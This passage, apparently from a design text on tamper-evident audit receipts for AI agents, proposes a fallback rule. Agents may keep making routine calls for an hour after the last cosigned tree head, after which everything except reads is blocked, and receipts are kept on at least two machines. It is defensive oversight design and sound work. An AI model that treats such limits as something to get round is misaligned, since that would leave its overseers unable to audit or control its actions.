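Agents also need a rule for receipts that stay unprotected for too long. For example, a company could let agents continue routine calls for an hour after the last cosigned tree head, then block everything except reads. The receipts should be on at least two machines by then.
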